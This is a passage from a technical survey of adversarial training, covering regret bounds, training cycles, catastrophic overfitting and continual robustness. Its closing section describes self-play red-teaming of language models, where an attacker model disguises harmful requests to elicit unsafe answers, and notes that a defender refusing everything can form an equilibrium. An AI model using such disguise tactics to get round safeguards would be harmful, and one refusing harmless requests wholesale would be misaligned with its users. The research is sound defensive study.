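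*Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) gives a guarantee on new data for two-layer networks of any width. It also proves that the attack works, which the theorems for wide networks do not address. Ordinary PGD raises a loss that can be high even when the classifier is right. Mianjy and Arora flip this loss so that the attack raises a lower bound on the number of errors. If a sufficiently strong adversarial example exists, their version of PGD takes a limited number of steps to find one that is nearly as strong.

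The bound relies on the strong assumption that a straight boundary separates the two classes with a margin $\gamma$ larger than the attack size $\nu$. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data can be classified without a neural network. Training takes about $\gamma^2/(\gamma-\nu)^2$ times as many steps as it would without an attack. This factor is 4 if the attack size is half the margin and 100 if it is nine tenths of the margin.

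Their guarantee also excludes attacks that make the network wrong by less than a threshold $\beta$. They show that smaller output weights can make $\beta$ as small as desired, but this shrinks the network's outputs in the same proportion, so the guarantee still excludes much the same attacks. The threshold disappears only when the network is linear.

### How quickly robustness grows

Regret bounds can also show how fast a classifier's *margin* grows, meaning the distance an attacker must move the nearest training point to change its classification. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods*, treat the training of a linear classifier as a game. One player chooses the classifier, and the other decides how much weight to put on each training example. If the best possible margin is $\gamma$ and the two players'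 average regrets add up to $C\le\gamma^2/4$, the resulting classifier has a margin of at least

$$\gamma-\frac{4C}{\gamma^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.2$, a combined regret of 0.001 guarantees a margin of 0.1, and 0.0001 guarantees 0.19. For adversarial training, Wang and colleagues add a player for each training example, who chooses that example's perturbation. For most kinds of perturbation, the best earlier bound on the shortfall in the margin was of order $\log n/\log T$, and theirs is of order $\log n/T$ or better. Ignoring constant factors, with 1,000 training examples the old bound falls to 0.1 after $10^{30}$ steps and the new one after about 70.

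It is unclear whether the faster rates, which require steps that grow as the loss falls, carry over to neural networks. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network of two ReLU units with two training points, at −1 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent, without an attack, moves the boundary towards the ideal position at 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. The distance left after a thousand steps takes about a million steps to halve, and about $10^{12}$ to halve again. Smorodinsky et al. warn that larger steps could overshoot in such a network and permanently switch off some of its units.

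Adversarial training can also be less steady than ordinary training when the model is simple. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations that predict the learning curve of such models on high-dimensional Gaussian data, including the loss of the latest iterate. For linear regression, no constant step size guarantees that adversarial training moves closer to the most robust model at every step, whereas a suitable one does in ordinary regression without noise. If adversarial training settles, the last iterate solves an ordinary regression with a penalty on large weights. This analysis gives more information about the last iterate than a regret bound does, but it relies on the exact formula for the worst perturbation.

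### Networks that learn features

The theorems for very wide networks show that adversarial training can succeed despite non-convexity, but they poorly explain why real networks become robust. They require enormous widths and describe networks whose hidden units learn almost nothing. *Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) recounts that, in the infinite-width limit of this kind of training, the hidden units' responses to each input stay the same throughout training. Fitting the training data exactly can even be harmful in this limit. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that stopping early gives the best possible rate for robust regression, while the adversarial risk of the smallest-norm function that fits every training point diverges.

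*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) offers a better possible explanation. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network that does learn features. Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the image's class, such as a cat's ears, and many contain a weak one, such as the texture of its fur. The attack is large enough to erase the weak feature but not the strong one.

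One of their simulations shows the mechanism. Each image has one patch with a feature of strength 2 and 15 patches with a feature of strength 1. Early in training, each feature's contribution to the weight updates is proportional to the sum of the cubes of its strengths, which is $2^3=8$ for the strong feature and $15\times1^3=15$ for the weak one. The network therefore learns the weak feature first. Ordinary training stops there, and the network has good accuracy on clean images but almost none under attack.

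In adversarial training, the attacker can change each value by up to 1.2. Once the network relies on the weak feature, the attack erases it, and the network gains nothing more from learning it. At least 0.8 of the strong feature survives, so the network keeps learning that feature. In the simulation, accuracy under attack stayed at zero for about 150 passes through the data and then rose.

For data of this kind with sufficiently many dimensions, Li and Li prove that the final model classifies every training image correctly under every permitted perturbation, and that its robust error on new images tends to zero. Although training uses only a one-step attack, the result covers the last iterate, stronger attacks and new data, which the theorem for wide networks does not. The proof directly tracks how the network learns each feature and does not use regret. *Toward Understanding Adversarial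 Distillation* (2026) proves a similar result, in which the network barely memorises noise, for training data without "unlearnable samples".

These guarantees depend on data designed to contain a feature that the attacker can't erase. Li and Li tested their account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and found that adversarial training favoured robust features while ordinary training favoured non-robust ones. But they identified the robust features from what an adversarially trained network represents, which partly guarantees this result. They leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work.

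## Why can training go round in circles?

A regret bound does not guarantee that the last model of a training run is good. If each update undoes the one before, the last model can be bad however long training continues. This problem is serious when the learner refits the model completely after every attack, but much less serious when it takes small gradient steps.

### A weight that keeps changing sign

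Suppose a classifier uses a single feature that averages 0.5 in the positive class and −0.5 in the negative class, and the attacker can shift it by up to 1. If the feature's weight is positive, the best attack lowers the feature by 1 on positive examples and raises it by 1 on negative ones. The positive class now averages −0.5, so a model refitted to the attacked data has a negative weight. The best attack on that model shifts the original data the other way, so the positive class averages 1.5. The next refit makes the weight positive again, and the cycle repeats.

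For example, suppose the feature $x$ is always either 0.5 or −0.5. Let the loss be the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-ywx)$, where $w$ is the weight and $y=\pm1$ is the label, and add a small penalty of $0.005w^2$. The refitted weight then alternates between −2 and 2/3. Without the penalty, the robust loss is $1-0.5w+|w|$, which is 4 at $w=-2$ and 4/3 at $w=2/3$. The lowest robust loss is 1, at $w=0$, where the model ignores the feature.

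Averaging the iterates doesn't help. The average weight is −2/3, which has a robust loss of 2 and misclassifies every clean example. The regret bound doesn't rule this out, because a best response to the latest attack is not a no-regret rule. The learner's average loss is 8/3, while a fixed weight of 2/3 would have averaged 2/3 against the same attacks, so regret grows by 2 in every round.

Balcan and colleagues prove that such sign changes occur generally in linear classifiers with this type of loss and penalty. They assume that the features are independent within each class and have opposite averages in the two classes. They call a feature *non-robust* if its class average is no larger than the attacker's budget. If the weight of a non-robust feature is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next, and vice versa.

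This doesn't rule out convergence, because a weight could still settle at zero. But Balcan and colleagues also show that if there are many non-robust features and the penalty is large enough, these features keep a substantial share of the total weight after every refit, so the weights never converge.

The game nevertheless has an equilibrium. In the example, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.5, so that both classes average zero. The feature no longer helps the defender, whose best weight is therefore 0, and against a weight of 0 no other attack does more damage. Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in their setting, that its classifier is unique, and that this classifier gives no weight to non-robust features. Alternating best responses miss it because the best attack on a nonzero weight uses the full budget. (The result of Pinot and colleagues that no deterministic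 equilibrium exists concerns attackers who pay a penalty.)

### What happens in experiments

Balcan and colleagues first tested this on synthetic data. Each example had one strong feature, which matched the label 70% of the time, and 2,000 non-robust features with class averages of ±0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The attacker could shift each feature by 0.02. The sum of the non-robust features averages 20 in one class and −20 in the other, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so it identifies the class almost perfectly. But the attacker can shift this sum by 40, which reverses its sign.

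Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Balcan and colleagues compared it with a method that minimises a loss containing the exact formula for the worst perturbation. This method was about 70% accurate both with and without an attack, which is what the strong feature alone can achieve. They prove that the method gives non-robust features no weight in any game of this kind. The experiment used a penalty coefficient of 0.01, but the non-convergence theorem requires one above 2 for these data, so the problem also occurs in cases the proof does not cover.

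The second test used a linear classifier to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with an attacker who could change each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range. Each round had one attack and five gradient steps. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 20% with alternating training and 80% with the exact formula. The weights also changed almost three times as much from round to round with alternating training. When the attacker could change pixels by 96/255 of the range, final accuracy under attack was 0% with alternating training and about 50% with the exact formula.

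With one gradient step per attack, the two methods were about equally robust. With two, the accuracy of alternating training under attack fell by 10 percentage points, and with three by almost 20. By Danskin's theorem, the first step after a worst-case attack is the same in both methods, though Balcan and colleagues call the one-step result surprising. Later steps differ because alternating training keeps using perturbations that the first step has made out of date.

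Standard adversarial training takes one gradient step per attack, so this experiment suggests it largely avoids this type of cycle. Even without an exact formula, training a neural network with a strong attack and a fresh perturbation for every step can come close to the same effect.

### Smaller steps and longer memories

In the single-feature example, a gradient step of size 0.01 lowers a positive weight by 0.005 and raises a negative one by 0.015, if we ignore the small penalty. The weight still goes up and down, but it ends up within 0.015 of zero, where the robust loss is at most about 1.01.

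Another option is to refit the model to all past attacks each round. Without a penalty, the weight still jumps between −2 and 2/3, but it is at 2/3 three times as often as at −2, so its average is 0. With the penalty, the jumps also shrink, because one more attack changes a large collection very little. After 10,000 rounds, each refit moves the weight by at most 0.015, the same as a gradient step of size 0.01.

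| Update rule | Weight late in training | Average weight | Highest robust loss late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit to the latest attack | Alternates between −2 and 2/3 | −2/3 | 4 |
| Refit to all past attacks, no penalty | Jumps between −2 and 2/3 | 0 | 4 |
| Refit to all past attacks, with penalty | Within 0.015 of 0 after 10,000 rounds | Close to 0 | About 1.01 |
| Gradient steps of size 0.01 | Within 0.015 of 0 | Close to 0 | About 1.01 |

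A long memory is therefore not enough to make the last iterate robust. The learner must also change the model only slightly in response to each new attack.

Charles, Rajput and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove a stronger version of this for linear classifiers. They assume that some boundary separates the training data with margin $\gamma$, and that the attacker can move each input by a straight-line distance of up to $\alpha<\gamma$. Their refitting learner stores every past attack and may choose any boundary that classifies all the data so far correctly. In the worst case, its margin can stay at or below $\epsilon\le\alpha$ for

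$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{c\,(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{(\gamma+\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

rounds, where $d$ is the number of features and $c$ is a constant.

Training can go round in circles with only two training points. In a space with many dimensions, exponentially many boundaries can point in well-separated directions. An attack on one boundary rules it out but leaves the others available, so in the worst case the learner may try them all. A learner that chose boundaries with large margins would avoid this, so the theorem doesn't show that every sensible way of refitting is slow.

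Gradient steps need far fewer rounds. The simplest case is a version of the perceptron that updates only when an attack succeeds. If inputs have length at most 1, Charles and colleagues show that it makes at most

$$\left(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma-\alpha}\right)^2$$

updates. With $\gamma=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.1$ this is 121, however many features there are. After the last update, no permitted attack on the training data succeeds. This is a mistake bound, and unlike the halving algorithm, the perceptron is cheap to run.

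In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles and colleagues prove that the robust loss for logistic regression falls almost in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ gradient steps. This bound covers the last iterate if each step uses the whole training set, but only the average iterate if each step uses one random example. Gradient descent without attacks may need exponentially many steps to reach a margin of $\alpha$, so the attacks speed up the search for a robust classifier considerably. The paper leaves non-separable data to future work.

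Small oscillations can still add up if there are very many non-robust features. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* studies logistic regression on data that some linear classifier separates even under attack. For any constant step size, the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest robust margin. But the paper constructs data on which the loss rises again infinitely often. Each weight on a non-robust feature keeps crossing zero, and the combined effect of these weights can exceed the progress on the strong feature.

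In this construction, the loss after $T$ steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. In ordinary training, a well-chosen large step size can speed up convergence. The construction is extreme, though, as it uses $16T^4$ non-robust features, or 16 trillion for a run of 1,000 steps. On any fixed dataset of this kind, the loss eventually falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

### When both players learn gradually

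Cycles can also occur when both players use no-regret learners. An example is the earlier game in which the loss is the product $\theta u$ of a model $\theta$ and an attack $u$, but with both now allowed to be any real number. The model moves downhill on this loss and the attack moves uphill. If they move continuously, the point $(\theta,u)$ travels round a circle centred on the equilibrium at $(0,0)$. The average of $\theta$ over a full turn is 0, but $\theta$ never settles. If both players take simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the path spirals outwards, and its distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 140 steps.

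Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, 2017) prove that this cycling is typical of zero-sum games with finitely many moves. They assume that the players adjust continuously and use *follow the regularised leader*, which picks the strategy that maximises total payoff so far minus a penalty that keeps the strategy from changing too abruptly. Multiplicative weights is one example. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves with positive probability, then almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often.

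Average regret in this continuous version falls in proportion to $1/t$, faster than the usual $1/\sqrt t$ for separate rounds, yet the strategies can still cycle forever. The proof relies on a quantity that stays constant along each path, much like the radius of the circle in the example, so a path that starts away from the equilibrium can't approach it. The strategies always converge if the game has only one equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. In other games without an equilibrium that uses every move, the players gradually abandon the moves that no equilibrium uses, and may then cycle among the rest.

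Cycles can also occur without convexity. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves similar results for a large class of games in which the loss is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other.

These theorems don't apply directly to ordinary adversarial training, where the attack starts afresh on each new model instead of changing gradually. If the loss is convex and the attack is perfect, ordinary adversarial training descends on the robust loss. Circling is a greater concern when the attacker is also an online learner, as in Pokutta and Xu's Theorem 4.4, which gives a guarantee only for the average model.

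*Optimistic* updates can fix this by extrapolating from the last two gradients. In the product example, the model's update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,(2u_t-u_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and the attack's update changes in the same way. With steps of 0.1, the path now spirals inwards, and its distance from the equilibrium halves about every 140 steps.

The benefit of optimism depends on the algorithm. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, compare two optimistic methods for zero-sum games. The average iterates of both methods approach an equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$. The last iterate of the optimistic gradient method has a guaranteed rate of $1/\sqrt T$, measured by how much the players could gain in total if each changed strategy alone. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic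 Hedge* (2025) describes a lower bound of the same order for this method, so its average iterate converges faster than its last iterate in the worst case.

The other method, optimistic multiplicative weights, has no such guarantee. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case, and gives a way to convert guarantees for averages into guarantees for last iterates. As the title of Cai and colleagues' paper indicates, this slow convergence happens because the algorithm does not forget old rounds fast enough. Refitting to the latest attack has the opposite problem and fails because it forgets earlier attacks entirely.

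### How much do deep networks cycle?

Studies of deep networks have mostly found fluctuating robustness and forgotten attacks, which are weaker evidence of going round in circles than a repeating cycle would be. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* that accuracy under attack oscillated early in training on CIFAR-10 with several versions of adversarial training. In a smaller experiment with two rings of points, they traced sudden losses of robustness to large movements of the decision boundary within a single pass through the data. They used a high learning rate in this experiment to imitate the difficulty of training on real images.

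Their remedy averages weights during training. After pass $n$, the method mixes the new weights with the previous mixture, giving the previous mixture a share of $(n+1)/(n+10)$, and training continues from the result. This share rises from 18% after the first pass to 93% after pass 120, so the model changes less and less between passes. The convex guarantee is for the average iterate taken at the end of training, so it doesn't cover this method.

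For a wide network on CIFAR-10, this mixing raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.8% to 52.8%, but accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack only from 47.8% to 48.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose more, from 24.0% to 29.5%. Liu and colleagues also designed the method to reduce a separate problem, the loss of robustness on test data late in training, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from less oscillation.

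In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) observed forgetting more directly. They trained a small network on points in a plane and found that, after pass 116, it had adapted to the attacks from that pass but made more errors on those from pass 115. Their remedy stores the perturbed inputs from the previous pass and adds a loss term that penalises the network for treating them differently from the clean inputs. This term gives more weight to stored inputs that the network still gets wrong.

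Adding this term to TRADES gave modest gains under AutoAttack:

| Dataset | TRADES alone | With stored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.0% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 49.7% | 51.6% |

With a 50% larger perturbation limit on CIFAR-10, the gain was only 0.3 points. Mahdi and colleagues found that storing attacks from one past pass worked better than storing more. This is a little surprising if the benefit comes from preventing cycles. In the single-feature example, refitting to the last two attacks would still make the weight cycle through 2/3, 2/3 and −2. The stored attacks may help mainly as extra training data, a benefit that Mahdi and colleagues also suggest.

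Networks may forget clean data as well as old attacks. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) warns that training only on newly selected adversarial examples can reduce performance on the original data, and mixes original examples back in to limit this.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* examines how adversarial training affects *sharpness*, the largest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights, in four types of network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with step size $\eta$, sharpness usually rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near that level. In adversarial training it also rises at first, but then oscillates with a downward trend. Small random perturbations did not have this effect on a convolutional network, so a loss function that changes from step to step is not enough to explain it. These runs used the whole training set for every step, unlike ordinary practice, and oscillating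 sharpness doesn't necessarily mean that the network keeps returning to the same weaknesses.

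## What if the attack used in training is weaker than, or different from, the one met later?

The regret bound on the robust loss includes the average attack gap, which ordinary training doesn't measure. Suppose each error counts as a loss of 1, and the average surrogate loss over a run is 0.1. The average robust loss is 0.1 plus the average attack gap, so it could be anything from 0.1 to 1. If a stronger attack fools the models on 40% of inputs, the lower limit rises to 0.4, and the average gap is at least 0.3. Reducing the upper limit requires proving that no permitted perturbation can do more than a certain amount of damage.

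Exact verification can bound PGD's attack gap for small networks. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, applied it to a small MNIST network that was 97.5% accurate under PGD. They proved that 96.8% of images were safe when the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range, so the gap was at most about 0.7 percentage points. For larger perturbations or larger datasets, the computation took too long.

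Training can also widen the gap. A change to the weights can lower the surrogate loss by making the model more robust or by making the attack worse at finding errors, and gradient descent does not distinguish between the two.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD is slow because every step needs another gradient computation. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), moves every pixel by the full limit $\epsilon$. Researchers had long dismissed it as a training attack because the resulting networks did not withstand PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it could work if each attack began at a random point in the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, they reached 45% accuracy under PGD in about 6 minutes of training. Training with 7-step PGD and the same additional speed-ups took 17 minutes.

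Their results varied greatly with the details of the attack. The limit was 8 brightness levels throughout:

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8 levels from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10 levels from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
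| One step of 16 levels from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues called the failure behind the two zeros *catastrophic overfitting*. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, although the network still resists the one-step attack. Five steps of PGD on a single batch are enough to detect the drop, and stopping then saves some robustness. They concluded that defenders don't need strong attacks during training, but the table suggests more caution, since increasing the step size from 10 levels to 16 removed all the robustness.

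In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded accuracy under both attacks during a collapse. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Measured as error rates, the surrogate loss fell from 56.5% to 13.3%, while the robust loss rose from at least 59.9% to 100%. The attack gap grew from at least 3.4 points to 86.7. The learner's regret would not have shown the collapse, because it is calculated from the surrogate losses, which fell.

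### Why the attack stops finding errors

Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations are too uniform, since they move each pixel by the full limit or not at all. To test this, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a model with a version of PGD that also moved every pixel by the full limit. The model's accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so the pixel changes do not need to vary in size. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the perturbation shorter on average. When both used early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7 levels and no random start did about as well as FGSM with a random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%.

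Length matters because FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image. If the loss is linear throughout the perturbation set, the gradient is the same everywhere and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. The more the gradient changes within the set, the further FGSM can fall short of the worst perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this change with *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass, so the gradient at the image carried almost no information about the rest of the set.

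The same thing happened in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a model's weights as its robustness collapsed. Within 100 training batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD. Pan then evaluated the weights along a straight line from this average to the collapsed weights, recomputing the training attack at each point. Along this line, 69–77% of the robustness disappeared but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, so gradient descent on that loss would do almost nothing to move the weights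 back.

The robust running average resembles the average iterate in the convex theory, although that theory gives no guarantee for the averaged weights of a neural network. Pan's measurements also show that a slightly better attack may not reveal the problem. The network's accuracy rose to 86% under three PGD steps of 2 levels each, which can't reach the limit of 8, while its accuracy under 10-step PGD collapsed.

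Two papers give other accounts of what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features shared by several classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network overfits to a particular trigger. These accounts could all be true of the same event. Gradient alignment is most closely connected to the bound because it explains why FGSM misses perturbations that PGD finds.

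### How well do the remedies work?

A random start mostly postpones the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable perturbation limit from 6 levels to 9, and that accuracy under PGD was zero at 10. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at 32 levels, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

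Dozens of variants have followed, and *SORA* (2026) groups many of them by whether they add randomness or adapt the step size, among other strategies. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty methods with the same network, training schedule and data. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Spread between runs | Training time |
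|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 0.3 | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 5.3 | 32 min |
| ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss | 32.5% | 25.3 | 49 min |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 0.6 | 94 min |
| LIET, which removes label information from the attack's starting point | 50.0% | 0.2 | 43 min |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 0.2 | 117 min |

The best single-step methods now come close to the robustness of PGD training with less than half the compute. Plain FGSM doesn't score zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under 10-step PGD on held-out images, so the procedure still uses a strong attack even when training uses a weak one. This selection doesn't always ensure robustness to other attacks. ELLE averaged 50.7% accuracy under 10-step PGD, 18 points more than under AutoAttack.

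Pan uses the same held-out test to trigger resets. When accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. The underlying method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack with resets averaged 50.5%, the same as for PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.2%, slightly above the 26.9% for PGD training, but no resets occurred there, so they can't explain that result.

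The evidence for the resets is still thin. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 points to 10 delayed the reset by one pass, and the final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The detailed measurements of drift come from plain FGSM, but the method fails in that setting, where the average eventually drifts too. In one collapsed run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared.

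### When new kinds of attack arrive over time

Even if the training attack always finds the worst perturbation in its set, that set may not include the perturbations the network meets later. For example, a network trained against small changes in brightness may meet an attacker who bends the image slightly or shifts its colours. Each newly discovered kind of attack enlarges the set of perturbations the network must withstand, and the robust loss on the old set gives no upper bound on the robust loss on the new one.

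Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, study a defender who trains against one attack, deploys the model and fine-tunes it whenever a new attack appears. They bound the difference between a model's losses under two attacks by how far each attack can move its *logits*, the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the logits for input $x$, and let $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ be the inputs that each attack can produce from it. If $L_1\ge L_2$ are the losses under the two attacks, then with probability at least $1-\rho$ over $n$ independent inputs,

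$$L_1-L_2\le\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

Here $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. If the logits barely move, neither attack can take the loss far from its value on the clean image, so the losses under the two attacks must be close.

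For cross-entropy, $M_1$ is $\sqrt2$. If each attack moves the logits by 0.5 on average, the first term is about 1.4. With 10,000 images, losses capped at 5 and $\rho=0.05$, the second term adds less than 0.1. This guarantee is loose, since random guessing among ten classes has a cross-entropy of 2.3. The cap is necessary because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The error rate is bounded, but it jumps as the logits change, so it has no finite $M_1$.

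A more serious limitation is that the bound requires the distance for the new attack, which the defender doesn't know in advance. If the less damaging attack never lowers the loss, $L_2$ is at least the clean loss, and the distance for the more damaging attack limits the difference by itself. Reducing the distance for a known attack therefore guarantees nothing about a worse one that appears later, though it may help in practice.

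Dai and colleagues add a penalty on the distance that a known attack can move the logits. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with four attacks in sequence. The first changes an image by a limited straight-line distance, the second bends it slightly, the third changes each pixel by a limited amount, and the fourth shifts its colours. The last column gives the share of images on which the network withstood all four:

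| Training | Distance | Bending | Per pixel | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack only | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% |
| The same, with penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on each new attack alone | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% |
| The same, with penalty | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% |
| Fine-tuned on a random known attack for each batch | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
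| The same, with penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the worst known attack for each image | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

The first two rows show the penalty's largest benefit, which was to raise accuracy against bending from 2% to 48% before the network had seen any bent images. Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone makes the network forget earlier ones, the same weakness as refitting a linear model to the latest attack. The penalty reduces this forgetting, but mixing in old attacks works better.

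Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image, without the penalty, gave the best result against all four attacks. Including initial training, it took just under 27 hours, the same as using random attacks with the penalty. The penalised method spends more of that time before deployment, so it can respond faster to the second and later discoveries. Training on all four attacks from scratch took 61 hours and reached 37.4%.

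Resistance to unfamiliar attacks is still low overall. In a test of twelve kinds of attack, a network trained on the first attack with a weaker penalty withstood all twelve on 5.9% of images, compared with 0.1% without the penalty. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), training from scratch beat fine-tuning.

### Language models trained against themselves

An attack on a language model is a text prompt meant to obtain a harmful answer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026), by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describes the standard procedure with an attacking model, in which developers train the attacker, train the defender on the resulting prompts, and repeat. This procedure resembles the alternating best responses that make linear classifiers cycle.

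Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, update both sides together instead. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. A round of the game goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a simple request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. It tries to disguise a harmful request or to make a harmless one look suspicious.
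2. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate classifier judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
4. The defender earns a reward for harmless answers and for refusing only harmful requests. The attacker receives the opposite reward, plus a bonus if its rewrite keeps the intent of the original request.
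5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the shared model to earn more reward in both roles.

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns an idealised version of this game. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and 0 for a refusal. By the theorem, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at an equilibrium. Suppose some prompt produced an unsafe answer. The attacker could use that prompt, so the defender would score −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so this would not be an equilibrium.

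The proof assumes that each prompt has a fixed answer, but language models usually sample their answers at random. With random answers, the same argument shows only that the expected score for each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gives an unsafe answer half the time and a perfect one otherwise meets this condition, and an attacker who can resubmit the prompt would soon get an unsafe answer.

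The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful model. If there is some prompt for which no answer scores higher than a refusal, a defender that refuses everything is part of an equilibrium. The paper's constrained version of the game prevents this by forbidding the defender to refuse harmless requests. But the proof compares the defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraint rules out, so the argument then requires a model that refuses harmful requests and safely answers all harmless ones, however the attacker words them. This is much like the perfectly robust model that mistake bounds assume.

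Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one. A result like Pokutta and Xu's Theorem 4.4 could partly provide that guarantee if both roles had low regret, but the paper proves no regret bound for either. Even with such a bound, the guarantee would apply to a model drawn at random from the training run, not necessarily to the final model.

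The measured gains are substantial but far from the theorem's ideal. Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of a fixed set of disguised harmful requests fell from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% after training only the defender on fixed attacks. The success rate of X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%.

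Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, it used a single tactic for 86% of its attacks, whereas in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%.

### Separate models with different aims

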